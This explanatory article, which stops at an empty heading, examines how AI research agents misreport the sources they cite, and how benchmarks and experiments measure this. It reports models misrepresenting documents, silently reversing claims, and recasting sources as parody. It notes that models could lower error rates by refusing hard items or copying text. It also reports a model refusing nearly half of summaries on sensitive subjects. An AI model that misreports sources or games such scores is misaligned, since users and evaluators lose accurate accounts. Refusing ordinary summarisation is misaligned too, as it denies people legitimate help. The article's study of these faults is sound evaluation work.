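# How AI agents misreport the sources they read, and how to check them

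## How a source-reading agent works and how its report can go wrong

A large language model produces text by predicting what should follow its input. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, in a loop. It acts, receives the result and picks its next action. A deep research agent plans a search, reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations. Perplexity, OpenAI and Google offer one. Ordinary chat assistants do much the same on a smaller scale when they search the web before answering.

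Citations are supposed to let readers check such a report. The early fear was that agents would fabricate them, citing works or pages that do not exist. Agents that search the web now rarely do this. More often, they cite a real page that does not contain what the report attributes to it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified* and found that the leading models' links nearly always worked, but the cited page supported the claim only 39 to 77% of the time. Fidelity, also called faithfulness or groundedness, is the degree to which a report's claims match the content of its sources.

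A short example makes the possible losses easier to follow. The drug, the trial and every number in this passage are inventions:

> **Trial A (invented).** We randomly assigned 412 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure to velorane or placebo. At 12 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen by 6.1 mmHg more with velorane than with placebo (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.2). At one year the difference was 0.8 mmHg (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 4.0), and we found no evidence of a lasting benefit.

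Systolic pressure is the upper of the two blood pressure readings. A confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. The interval at one year includes zero, so the one-year result is null.

### From question to cited report

The agent first turns the question into short search queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts ran to more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Suppose a user writes that her mother is 74, has taken the same blood pressure drug for years, and might do better on velorane in the long run. A query such as "velorane blood pressure trial results" leaves out the mother's age and the long-term question. Later queries may restore such details,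 since Amani and colleagues also found that agents make their queries more specific from one round of searching to the next, adding dates, places and names.

ChatGPT gathered about 43 addresses per prompt and DeepSeek about 14. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The agent then has to choose which of these pages to open. If it opens a press release about velorane's first 12 weeks instead of the trial itself, it may never see the one-year result. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out a deeper problem in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, which is that many retrieval systems rank texts by how similar their numerical representations are to the query's. A paper that refutes a treatment mentions the same drug and symptom as a paper that supports it, so both score high. The researchers conclude that neither scale nor better training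 can fix the resulting mismatches between claims and citations. Their argument is sound for ranking, but it doesn't apply to the model that later reads the page, which can tell a refutation from a confirmation if it receives the relevant sentences.

Part of a web page often doesn't reach the model. A fetching tool has to turn the page into text, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, describes several ways material can go missing. The tool truncates pages that exceed the developer's size limit, may return a stored copy older than the live page, and does not support pages that a browser must assemble with JavaScript. In its February 2026 version, Claude can write code that filters a page before the model sees any of it. Menus and other clutter also take up room. In one test in *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, they filled roughly the first 60 to 65%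 of a short page, by the model's own estimate.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, went further. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer's analysis, reports that its fetching tool cut the converted page at 100 KB and passed it to a small, fast model, which was told to answer concisely and keep any quotation within 125 characters. Zyte, a web-scraping company, quotes Anthropic's own documentation as saying that the main model usually receives this answer, "not the raw page", and that the tool is "lossy by design". The sentence about 12 weeks in the velorane passage is 144 characters long, so quoting it within the limit would mean cutting something, most likely the confidence interval.

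Larger systems divide the reading among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout that three top-ranked open-source research systems share. A searcher condenses the retrieved pages. A researcher writes notes, with citations, from the condensed text. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, assembles the final report from the notes, often without seeing the pages. The paper likens this arrangement to the game of telephone. In the MS-Agent system, a small model summarises each page separately and sees at most its first 50,000 characters.

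Developers accept these losses because dividing the work improves results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that a lead model with sub-agents beat a single model by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. The same post states that "the essence of search is compression," a line the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. But compression has to leave something out. A summariser that keeps only the headline of the velorane trial will keep the fall at 12 weeks and omit the age limit, the interval and the null result.

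During drafting, the orchestrator combines notes from many pages into prose. It can merge two findings, make a cautious claim sound more certain, fill a gap with something the model learned in training, or drop a citation. In an example from Hirsch and colleagues, a researcher's note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders linked to the letter, but the orchestrator left out the link when it paraphrased the note.

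Sometimes one model writes a sentence and another adds the citation. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a design with a separate citation sub-agent. The orchestrator in Nvidia's AI-Q, another of the three open-source systems, can call up a list of page titles and addresses, so it can cite a page based on its title alone. A model may also attach a source to a claim that it produced without relying on that source, which researchers call a post-rationalised citation. Answers can also omit sources that support their claims. Amani and colleagues found that between 14 and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by search results that the answer never cited.

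The form of a citation affects how long it takes to check a claim. In OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, a citation consists of a URL, a title, and start and end positions. OpenAI's technical reference defines those positions as places in the model's own message, so the reader has to search the whole cited page for the supporting passage. Anthropic's citation feature splits a supplied document into sentences and points to the ones meant to support the claim, which makes a mismatch much quicker to spot.

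Some systems finish with a reviewer model. Rasheed and colleagues observe that it often works from the same evidence as the writer. In that case, the reviewer can catch a report that contradicts the notes, but it can't detect whether the notes misstate the source page.

### Four questions about a citation

Studies of citation quality often report a single rate of "hallucinated" or "valid" citations, but that number means little until the reader knows what the researchers checked. They may have checked whether the source exists, whether it is the work named, whether it is on the topic, or whether it supports the claim.

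A dead link does not prove that the agent invented a source, because pages move and disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates stale addresses, which once worked, from invented ones, and most of the dead links from one research agent were stale. Anthropic's fetching tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the agent cannot use it to open an address it has just invented, but the model can still write such an address in its report.

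It is harder to establish which paper a reference identifies. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for checking manuscripts, notes that language models routinely mix the details of several papers, so that a reference's DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) leads to one paper and its preprint number to another. Both papers exist, but the reference describes neither. Checkers need explicit thresholds to decide when a reference is wrong enough to matter. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) records a major error when title similarity is below 0.90, author-list similarity is below 0.50, the years differ by more than one, or the identifiers conflict. It separately records whether the reference could be verified at all. The annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026) used one label, "hallucinated", both for references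 with no matching record that they could find and for references whose core details were demonstrably inconsistent. A garbled reference to a real paper therefore counts as a fabrication in *CiteAudit* but as an error in the details in the GPT-5.5 study.

Checking whether a cited page is on the same topic as a claim is a weak test of whether it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues had a model compare each claim with up to 5,000 characters of the cited page and decide whether both were about the same subject. Trial A would pass this test as a source for nearly any sentence about velorane and blood pressure, including a false one.

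Only the question of support is directly about fidelity. It also takes the most work to answer, because someone has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested for a working link, a relevant page and factual support. They did not test for identity, so a report could name Trial A, link to a news story about Trial A, and pass all three tests. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) added a "right-paper" check, in which software compares the title on a downloaded paper's first page with the reference before judging any claim.

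### Fidelity and truth

Suppose Trial A enrolled 142 people, but a typing error in the paper gives the number as 412. A report that repeats 412 is faithful to the paper but false. If the model picked up the right figure elsewhere and reports 142, the claim is true, but the cited source does not support it. Mocan and colleagues likewise distinguish fact-checking, which judges a claim against everything known, from checking a reference, which judges only whether the named source supports the claim.

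An agent that accurately repeats a false source has made a mistake in choosing and weighing sources. Comparing the report with the source can't expose this mistake, because the two agree. Finding it takes a second source or some reason to distrust the first. Scholars had this problem long before language models. Mocan and colleagues recount Greenberg's finding that an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority simply by repetition. An author who copied that claim correctly from an earlier paper would have passed any check against that paper.

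The distinction is harder to apply in a system with several agents, because each agent's source is the previous agent's output. Hirsch and colleagues traced one such chain in AI-Q. A search tool's summary said that an office of the US Space Force had committed to sharing tracking data with NASA and allied partners, but none of the retrieved pages contained this commitment. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links, and the orchestrator summarised the researcher's output. Both were faithful to what they had received, but the report was unfaithful because its links led to real articles that didn't mention the commitment. For a reader, the proper comparison is therefore always with the cited page, though comparing an agent's output with its own input helps to find where an error began.

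### How a report can distort one trial

Two of the common faults involve a second source. Trial B, also invented, counted falls among 1,900 adults over 70 who received velorane or placebo. Within a year, 9% of the velorane group fell, compared with 6% of the placebo group.

| Fault | Sentence in the report | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Trial A found more falls among patients on velorane. | The finding belongs to Trial B. |
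| Conflation | In a trial of 1,900 adults, velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo. | The sample comes from Trial B and the result from Trial A. |
| Unfaithful summary (dropped qualification) | In adults aged 40 to 65, velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo. | "At 12 weeks" has gone, and the effect now looks permanent. |
| Unfaithful summary (overgeneralised finding) | Velorane lowers blood pressure in adults. | One result, in one age group, has become a general rule. |
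| Altered quotation | The authors "found no lasting benefit". | The authors wrote "no evidence of a lasting benefit". |
| Selective quotation | At 12 weeks, pressure "had fallen by 6.1 mmHg more in the velorane group". | Every word is accurate, but the report never mentions the one-year result. |

Misattribution and conflation look alike, but they need different corrections. Changing the citation to Trial B fixes the misattributed sentence, but no citation can support the conflated one because it describes a trial that nobody ran.

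Leaving "evidence of a" out of the quotation changed its meaning. The interval at one year runs from −2.4 to 4.0 mmHg, so the data still allow for a modest lasting benefit. The authors failed to find one, but they did not show that there is none. Readers also expect quotation marks to contain exact wording, and language models do not reliably copy. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model pick out sentences from cited papers. Because such a model may shorten or paraphrase, they matched each sentence it returned against the original text, and fewer than 0.1% failed every match. An agent that writes from another model's summary has no original text to match against.

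How serious each fault is depends on the reader. He and colleagues sorted citations in journal articles under six labels: unrelated, peripheral, misreported, contradicted, partially supported and accurate. The first four count as major errors. "Partially supported", which includes overgeneralisation and overstatement, counts as minor. That ranking is reasonable for an editor with a long list of references to check. It would serve the woman with the 74-year-old mother less well, because the sentence most likely to mislead her, that velorane lowers blood pressure in adults, would count as a minor error. The selective quotation would probably be labelled "accurate", because it matches the corresponding statement in the source in scope and strength.

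### Support, atomic claims and two measures

A source supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim based on the source alone. This holds even if the reader knows from elsewhere that the claim is wrong.

Sentences are awkward units for this judgement because they often hold several facts. A checker can split a longer sentence into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. Hirsch and colleagues found a sentence in a researcher's notes that put an investment by the accounting firm PwC at $1 billion, or roughly 0.5% of annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release gave the $1 billion but not the percentage. The sentence fails if judged as a whole, but splitting it into two atomic claims shows the checker that only the percentage needs fixing.

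Two measures summarise such judgements over a whole report. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and had human annotators apply them to four commercial search engines. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) then automated the scoring in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, using a benchmark named ALCE. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that nine later studies used ALCE.

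Sentences with several citations need a rule for partial support. Under the one that Liu and colleagues adopted, a citation counts as correct if it fully supports its sentence by itself. A citation that supports only part of the sentence counts if all the sentence's citations together support the whole of it and no single one does so alone. Precision is then

(full supporters + partial supporters that count) ÷ all citations.

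Here is an invented report of five sentences, all of which need a citation:

| Sentence | Cites | Do its citations fully support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial A enrolled 412 adults aged 40 to 65. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Velorane lowered systolic pressure at 12 weeks in adults aged 40 to 65, while more adults over 70 fell on velorane than on placebo. | A, B | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
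| 3. Velorane lowered systolic pressure at 12 weeks, and the effect lasted a year. | A | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4. At one year the difference from placebo was 0.8 mmHg. | none | No | none |
| 5. At 12 weeks it had been 6.1 mmHg. | A, B | Yes, A alone | 1 of 2 |

Sentences 1, 2 and 5 have full support, so citation recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Of the report's six citations, two fully support their sentences (Trial A in sentences 1 and 5) and two more count because they jointly support sentence 2, so precision is (2 + 2) ÷ 6, or 67%.

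Both figures depend on conventions that vary between studies, so a recall of 60% in one study is not directly comparable with 60% in another. Sentence 4 is correct, and Trial A would support it, but it lowers recall because it has no citation. Onweller and colleagues let a citation at the end of a passage cover the uncited sentences before it. If sentence 4 shared sentence 5's citations under that rule, recall would rise to 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and precision would fall to 5 ÷ 8, or 63%. Researchers also disagree about which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones, while Hirsch and colleagues exempted transitions, summaries and inferences from what the report had already established.

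Neither measure detects omissions. A report containing only the sentence "In Trial A, systolic pressure had fallen by 6.1 mmHg more on velorane than on placebo at 12 weeks" and a link to the trial scores 100% on both.

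## Benchmarks that give the model the document

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare many models under the same conditions. A simple way to test fidelity is to give the model a document, ask for something the document can supply, and tell the model to use nothing else. Because the model has the whole text, no information can be lost in searching, fetching pages or passing on notes, and any unsupported claim in the answer comes from the model itself.

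The rule against outside knowledge is strict. A model that corrected the misprinted number of participants in Trial A from memory would fail.

Two public leaderboards use this design on a large scale: Google's FACTS Grounding and one from Vectara, a company that builds systems for answering questions from retrieved documents.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 tasks, for which outside raters took documents from the web and wrote requests about them. One rater supplied a study of pregnancies in women over 40 and asked for the outcomes across three kinds of complications. Another supplied a text on federal marijuana prosecutions and asked what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, had concluded. Other documents come from finance, technology and retail. The documents average 2,500 tokens (a token is a word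 or part of one), and the longest has 32,000. Google keeps half the tasks private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

The documents were already on the web, so the models' training data may have included them. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new and that no leading model has a special advantage, because all of them were trained on large amounts of web text. That is a fair defence of the ranking but a weaker defence of the scores, because a model that remembers a document can write a supported sentence without using the copy in the prompt, and the sentence will still count as grounded.

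Other language models judge the answers in two steps. They first decide whether the document supports everything in the answer, which fails if even one claim is unsupported. The researchers tried seven judging prompts on 402 answers that people had labelled, and kept the best prompt for each judge. With one of the chosen prompts, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), and must copy out the excerpt that backs each "supported" label.

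The second step screens out answers that say too little to be useful. A model asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy could reply that wind is clean and renewable "but it has some challenges too". The document supports that answer, but the user learns almost nothing from it. The judges mark such answers ineligible, and ineligible answers count as failures. In the original version, all three judges had to agree that an answer was ineligible, and the step lowered no model's average score by more than three points.

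A model's score is then the percentage of its answers that are both grounded and eligible, averaged over the judges and over the public and private tasks. Because one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer, the score can be much lower than the percentage of claims that are grounded. Suppose a model gets each claim right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and one with five claims passes with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. So a model that scores 67 may get only one claim in 50 wrong, and it could gain more than 20 points by making fewer claims per answer.

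Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.8% of the public answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 50.2% of the same answers. Judges also rated their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average, so Google averages the scores from several judges.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but used two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its December 2025 results cover 15 models, all now about a year old or older. The table also gives each model's score on FACTS Search, a companion test in which the model uses a search tool to answer a hard factual question and the judge checks only whether the final answer is correct.

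| Model | Grounding (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
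| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 67.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 66.2 |

The models rank quite differently in the two columns. Gemini 3 Pro had the best search score by six points but was less faithful to a supplied document than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 found the right answer to three in four search questions but failed nearly two in three grounding tasks. A model that is good at finding correct answers may therefore be poor at reporting what a document says, so someone choosing a model for a research agent cannot judge its faithfulness from its search score.

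The difference between the top scores, 83.6 in the original version and 74.2 in the new one, is not evidence of a decline, because the judges changed and no model appears in both sets of results. The rankings of individual models also need some caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are judges that are also being ranked, while Anthropic no longer has a model among the judges and xAI never had one. If the new judges favour themselves about as much as the old ones did, that could reorder models with close scores, but it would not explain the seven-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and it did not help o3.

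### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has published models' hallucination rates since 2023, where a hallucination is content in a summary that is inconsistent with the source. For the original version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara sent each model 1,000 short texts, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news articles, and asked for a concise summary of each. It compared the models on the 831 texts that none of them refused to summarise. The judge is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a smaller model that Vectara trained for the purpose and also sells.

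By August 2025 this test barely separated strong models from weak ones. A dozen models had rates below 1.4%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 1.4%, or about 12 faulty summaries out of 831, while the leader had about five. Lower down, the order made little sense. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, had a rate of 1.9%, while o3 had 6.8%. Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.1. News stories are short and plainly written, and they put the main facts first, so even a weak model can summarise them accurately.

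After acknowledging that the top models had similar scores, Vectara built a harder test and launched it just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. The test has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The company classes about half of them as high complexity, such as a page from a chip manual that explains which pins select the boot mode. In the prompt, Vectara now tells the model not to infer anything and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length. A model that cannot summarise the text must reply with a set sentence.

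HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is

summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ summaries the model wrote.

The hallucination rate doesn't count articles the model refuses, so a model can lower its rate by refusing articles it would get wrong. If a model would get 10 of every 100 articles wrong but refuses five of those 10, its rate falls from 10% to 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3%. Vectara is aware of the problem and publishes an answer rate next to the hallucination rate. Its chart of the best 25 models leaves out any that answered less than 95% of the time, but the model in this example answers exactly 95% and would meet that cutoff.

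On the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first, with a rate of 3.3%. It had been 44th on the old test. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates rose with article length and were consistently higher for complex articles. The prompt also changed, so harder articles don't fully explain the rise in GPT-5's rate from 1.4%, but much of the near-perfect record on the old test must have been due to its articles being easy.

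Google and Vectara both found Gemini 3 Pro less faithful than an older Gemini model. They used different documents and judges, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either ranking alone. Their percentages are not comparable, because Google asks for long answers to varied requests and counts evasive answers as failures, while Vectara asks for one short summary and ignores refusals. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Vectara and three universities, reports that models still often add unsupported or contradictory material even when they have the relevant text.

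Subtracting a benchmark's error rate from a complete agent's does not show how many errors are caused by search, because Onweller and colleagues counted individual citations and these leaderboards count whole answers.

### Summaries of scientific papers

Scientific papers, unlike most news articles, depend on qualifiers like "in adults aged 40 to 65". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested for overgeneralisation by comparing 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for conclusions broader than the original study warranted.

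Most of the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. Later models have long since replaced the newest ones tested, which included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this trend may not have continued.

Two of the same models were on Vectara's old leaderboard, where GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 4.0%. Part of the gap between the studies surely comes from the material, and the rest probably comes from what each counted as an error. "Velorane lowers blood pressure in adults" doesn't invent anything or contradict Trial A, whose participants were all adults, so a general-purpose detector could easily miss it. Someone looking for overgeneralisation would mark it immediately. A low rate on a news benchmark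 is therefore no evidence that a model avoids overgeneralising.

The accuracy prompt that failed is also the easiest remedy for a developer to try. Both leaderboards already give models strict instructions to stay within the text. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. That may help, but it can't be enough for every model, because some still had rates of unsupported claims above 10% when Vectara ran its old test at temperature 0, the lowest setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest routinely testing models for overgeneralisation, as the leaderboards do for unsupported claims.

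### Several documents at once

Benchmarks that give the model a single document can test whether it misstates that document, but not whether it confuses one source with another. That confusion is most likely when a model has many sources to combine, and research agents usually combine dozens of pages.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately models summarise several documents at once. They built two benchmarks from news stories and conversations in which annotators had already marked the insights on each topic. A model received a set of documents and had to summarise what they contained on one topic. Across five models, an average of up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, and errors were more common towards the end of the summary.

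The 75% figure is far higher than Vectara's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 75% is a maximum, and it comes from models released in 2024 or before. Belem and colleagues also measured the share of a summary's content that was unfaithful, while Vectara counts the share of summaries with a fault. Still, even a fraction of that rate would be serious in a system that writes its report from many pages.

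The result is only indirect evidence about conflation, because a hallucinated sentence may mix two documents or may be an invention unrelated to either. A cleaner experiment would give a model Trial A alone, then Trial B alone, then both together. It would count the errors that appear only in the last run and combine a fact from one trial with a fact from the other.

Conflation can also be hard for automated judges to detect. One of the FACTS judging prompts lets the judge combine several excerpts to support a sentence, which is sensible when a claim rests on two passages. But with Trials A and B in the same prompt, a careless judge could take "1,900 adults" from one and "6.1 mmHg" from the other and accept a sentence about a trial that never took place. A careful judge would reject that sentence, because the prompt requires that the excerpts together fully support it.

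Because errors tend to come later in a summary, a reviewer who checks only the opening paragraphs of a long report and trusts the rest may be checking the most accurate part. A test of summaries can't show whether the pattern holds in reports of several thousand words.

### What the answer leaves out

Like citation recall and precision, the measures so far cover only what the model wrote, so a selective quotation would score well on all of them.

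The eligibility step in FACTS Grounding is meant to stop models from saying too little, but in the original version the judges decided whether an answer was adequate without seeing the document. Jacovi and colleagues compared two prompts for the step, one that showed the judge the user's request and one that also showed the document. They adopted the first because all three judges agreed better with human labels when using it. The judges could then recognise a vague answer, but they could not tell when a specific and confident one had skipped half the findings. If a user asked what Trial A found, an answer that gave only the 12-week result would probably pass both steps.

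To detect an omission, a judge needs a list of what the answer should contain. For the FACTS suite's test of questions about images, human annotators listed the relevant facts for each of about 1,500 questions and marked the essential ones. A judge then checks whether the answer includes the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

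Different models did best on the two verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest pass rate on coverage, at 68.4%, but avoided contradictions in only 57.3% of cases. GPT-5 mini did best at avoiding contradictions, at 65.1%, but passed on coverage in only 58.8% of cases. Cheng and colleagues describe the Gemini models as leaning towards completeness and the GPT models towards precision. A benchmark that checked only for false statements would rank GPT-5 mini first without showing that it left out more than Gemini 3 Pro. Every model passed both verdicts in fewer than 47% of cases.

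The method would also work for documents. For Trial A, an annotator might list two essential facts: the fall at 12 weeks and the absence of evidence for a benefit at one year. An answer that left out one of these facts would lose a point, even if it reported the other accurately. For a disputed question, the list could include the main finding on each side.

Scoring answers against a list of essential facts has two weaknesses. First, someone has to write a list for every question and decide which facts are essential, which depends on who is asking. Second, the pass mark is low. When Cheng and colleagues checked the judge against human raters, they turned the percentage of essential facts into a yes or no at a threshold of 50%. An answer with one of Trial A's two essential facts would be exactly at that threshold.

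### How far the scores carry over to agents

The documents in these tests are easier to read than much of what agents have to read. FACTS documents average 2,500 tokens, or roughly 10,000 characters of English, which is a fifth of what the page summariser in MS-Agent can take in at once. The Google team excluded scanned PDFs that software had turned into unreadable text, as well as requests that called for expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. Those choices make the judging more reliable, because raters can see whether a simple document supports a simple statement. But research agents are often asked to read clinical trials, court rulings and company accounts, and results on Vectara's new test, broken down by length and complexity, suggest that models do worse on such material.

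These tests also don't require the model to choose between sources or cite them, so a model can top both leaderboards without having to match a claim to the right page. Vectara noted in 2025 that models answering from several search results sometimes credit the wrong one, and planned a separate leaderboard for citation accuracy. It still argued that how accurately a model summarises is a good indicator of how accurately it will answer from retrieved documents, since its job there is to summarise what the search found. I accept that for condensing a single page, but an agent writing a full report has many other steps to complete.

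Finally, a model can raise its score by copying or by saying little. Vectara concedes that a program that pasted sentences from the article would get a perfect score, and advises against using its leaderboard alone to judge a model. The 20% limit in the new prompt rules out pasting the whole article, but a model could still paste the first 200 words of a 1,000-word article. The limit also forces omissions. The velorane passage has about 60 words, so the summary can have only 12. "Velorane lowered systolic pressure at 12 weeks, without evidence of lasting benefit" uses all 12 and leaves out the participants' ages. A summary that reported only the drop in pressure would get the same score.

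Short summaries can still score badly. On the old test, Google's Flan-T5-large wrote the shortest summaries of any model, averaging 21 words, and HHEM flagged 18.3% of them. Among capable models, though, summary length may account for part of a small difference in scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words and had 0.7% of its summaries flagged, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 107 words and had 4.2% flagged. Some of that gap may reflect how much each model included.

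## Experiments on why models depart from their sources

Researchers can learn from a benchmark score how often a model misstates a document, but little about why. To find a cause, they change one thing, such as a date in the document or the grader used in training, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Many common explanations of misreporting rest on weaker evidence, such as a comparison between models that differ in several ways at once.

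### When the document contradicts the model's training

If a supplied document agrees with what the model learned in training, the answer doesn't show which of the two the model relied on. Researchers therefore replace a name or date in the document with a false one and ask a question about it. If the model gives the true answer, it has fallen back on its training. A test of fidelity counts the false answer as correct because it shows that the model followed the document.

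*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with setting out this kind of experiment in 2021. Early results conflicted. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Longpre's team found that models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed a contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's team had swapped names inside existing passages, so other details still fitted the old answer, whereas Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the new one. Jeripity Venkata thinks this difference explains the gap, which is plausible, but his own experiments don't vary how coherent the passage is.

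One experiment varied what happened before five models saw a false sentence. It used 450 questions, many of them about the makers of films and books. When the false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answers before seeing the same sentence, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and DeepSeek V3 followed it only 53.4% of the time. Models were least likely to abandon their answers about well-known facts. After answering first, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about obscure facts and 71.7% of those about famous ones. The changed conversation caused the drop, but the drop can't be attributed to answering first alone, because the second prompt also told the model that a new source disagreed. An agent that forms a view early and then keeps searching may be in a similar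 position, but the experiment did not show this.

Instructions made the largest difference. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude followed it 7.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%. Telling a model to use only the document is the simplest remedy, and it works well in the simplest case, where the document is one sentence and the answer is a name.

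Models summarise a document less faithfully when they have been trained to disbelieve what it says. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of a report on a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one asserted a claim the model accepts and the other asserted the opposite. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs true and fictitious documents in the same way, because a rewritten passage may simply be harder to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Because only the claim changed, this is causal evidence that disagreement makes summaries less faithful.

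The size of the gap doesn't show how badly a reader would be misled. On documents about sensitive subjects, such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused to write the summary in 46.6% of cases and reversed the document's claim in only 1.3%. A refusal is inconvenient, but the reader can see it. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without comment in 46.9% of cases, which would leave readers believing the source said the opposite of what it did. That failure may depend on the documents' official tone. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models reversed the claim in two of 4,592 responses. They more often hedged, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims".

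Zahraei and colleagues also investigated when the gap appears during training. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers and then, in preference training, show it pairs of answers with one marked as better. Tulu-3 70B's gap was 4.2 points after the first stage and 31.2 after the second. To help identify the cause, the researchers retrained a smaller model with the safety examples removed. Its faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on sensitive subjects, but the gap across all subjects shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and the model did slightly worse on factual and mathematical documents. Safety training is therefore a cause of misreporting on sensitive subjects, but most of the overall gap must come from something else.

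The researchers also tested several remedies. Marking the faithful summary as the better one in each preference pair and repeating that stage of training cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Prompting was less dependable. An explicit instruction to be faithful raised the typical model's overall score by 8.8 points but made five of fifteen models worse. One of them, Gemma-3 12B, had often summarised a disputed claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, which the researchers rightly counted as faithful. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers because it banned opinions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the summary made some models less faithful. Claude's share of faithful summaries of disagreeable documents fell to 10.3%, often because it recast the source as a parody or a thought experiment.

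### Post-rationalised citations

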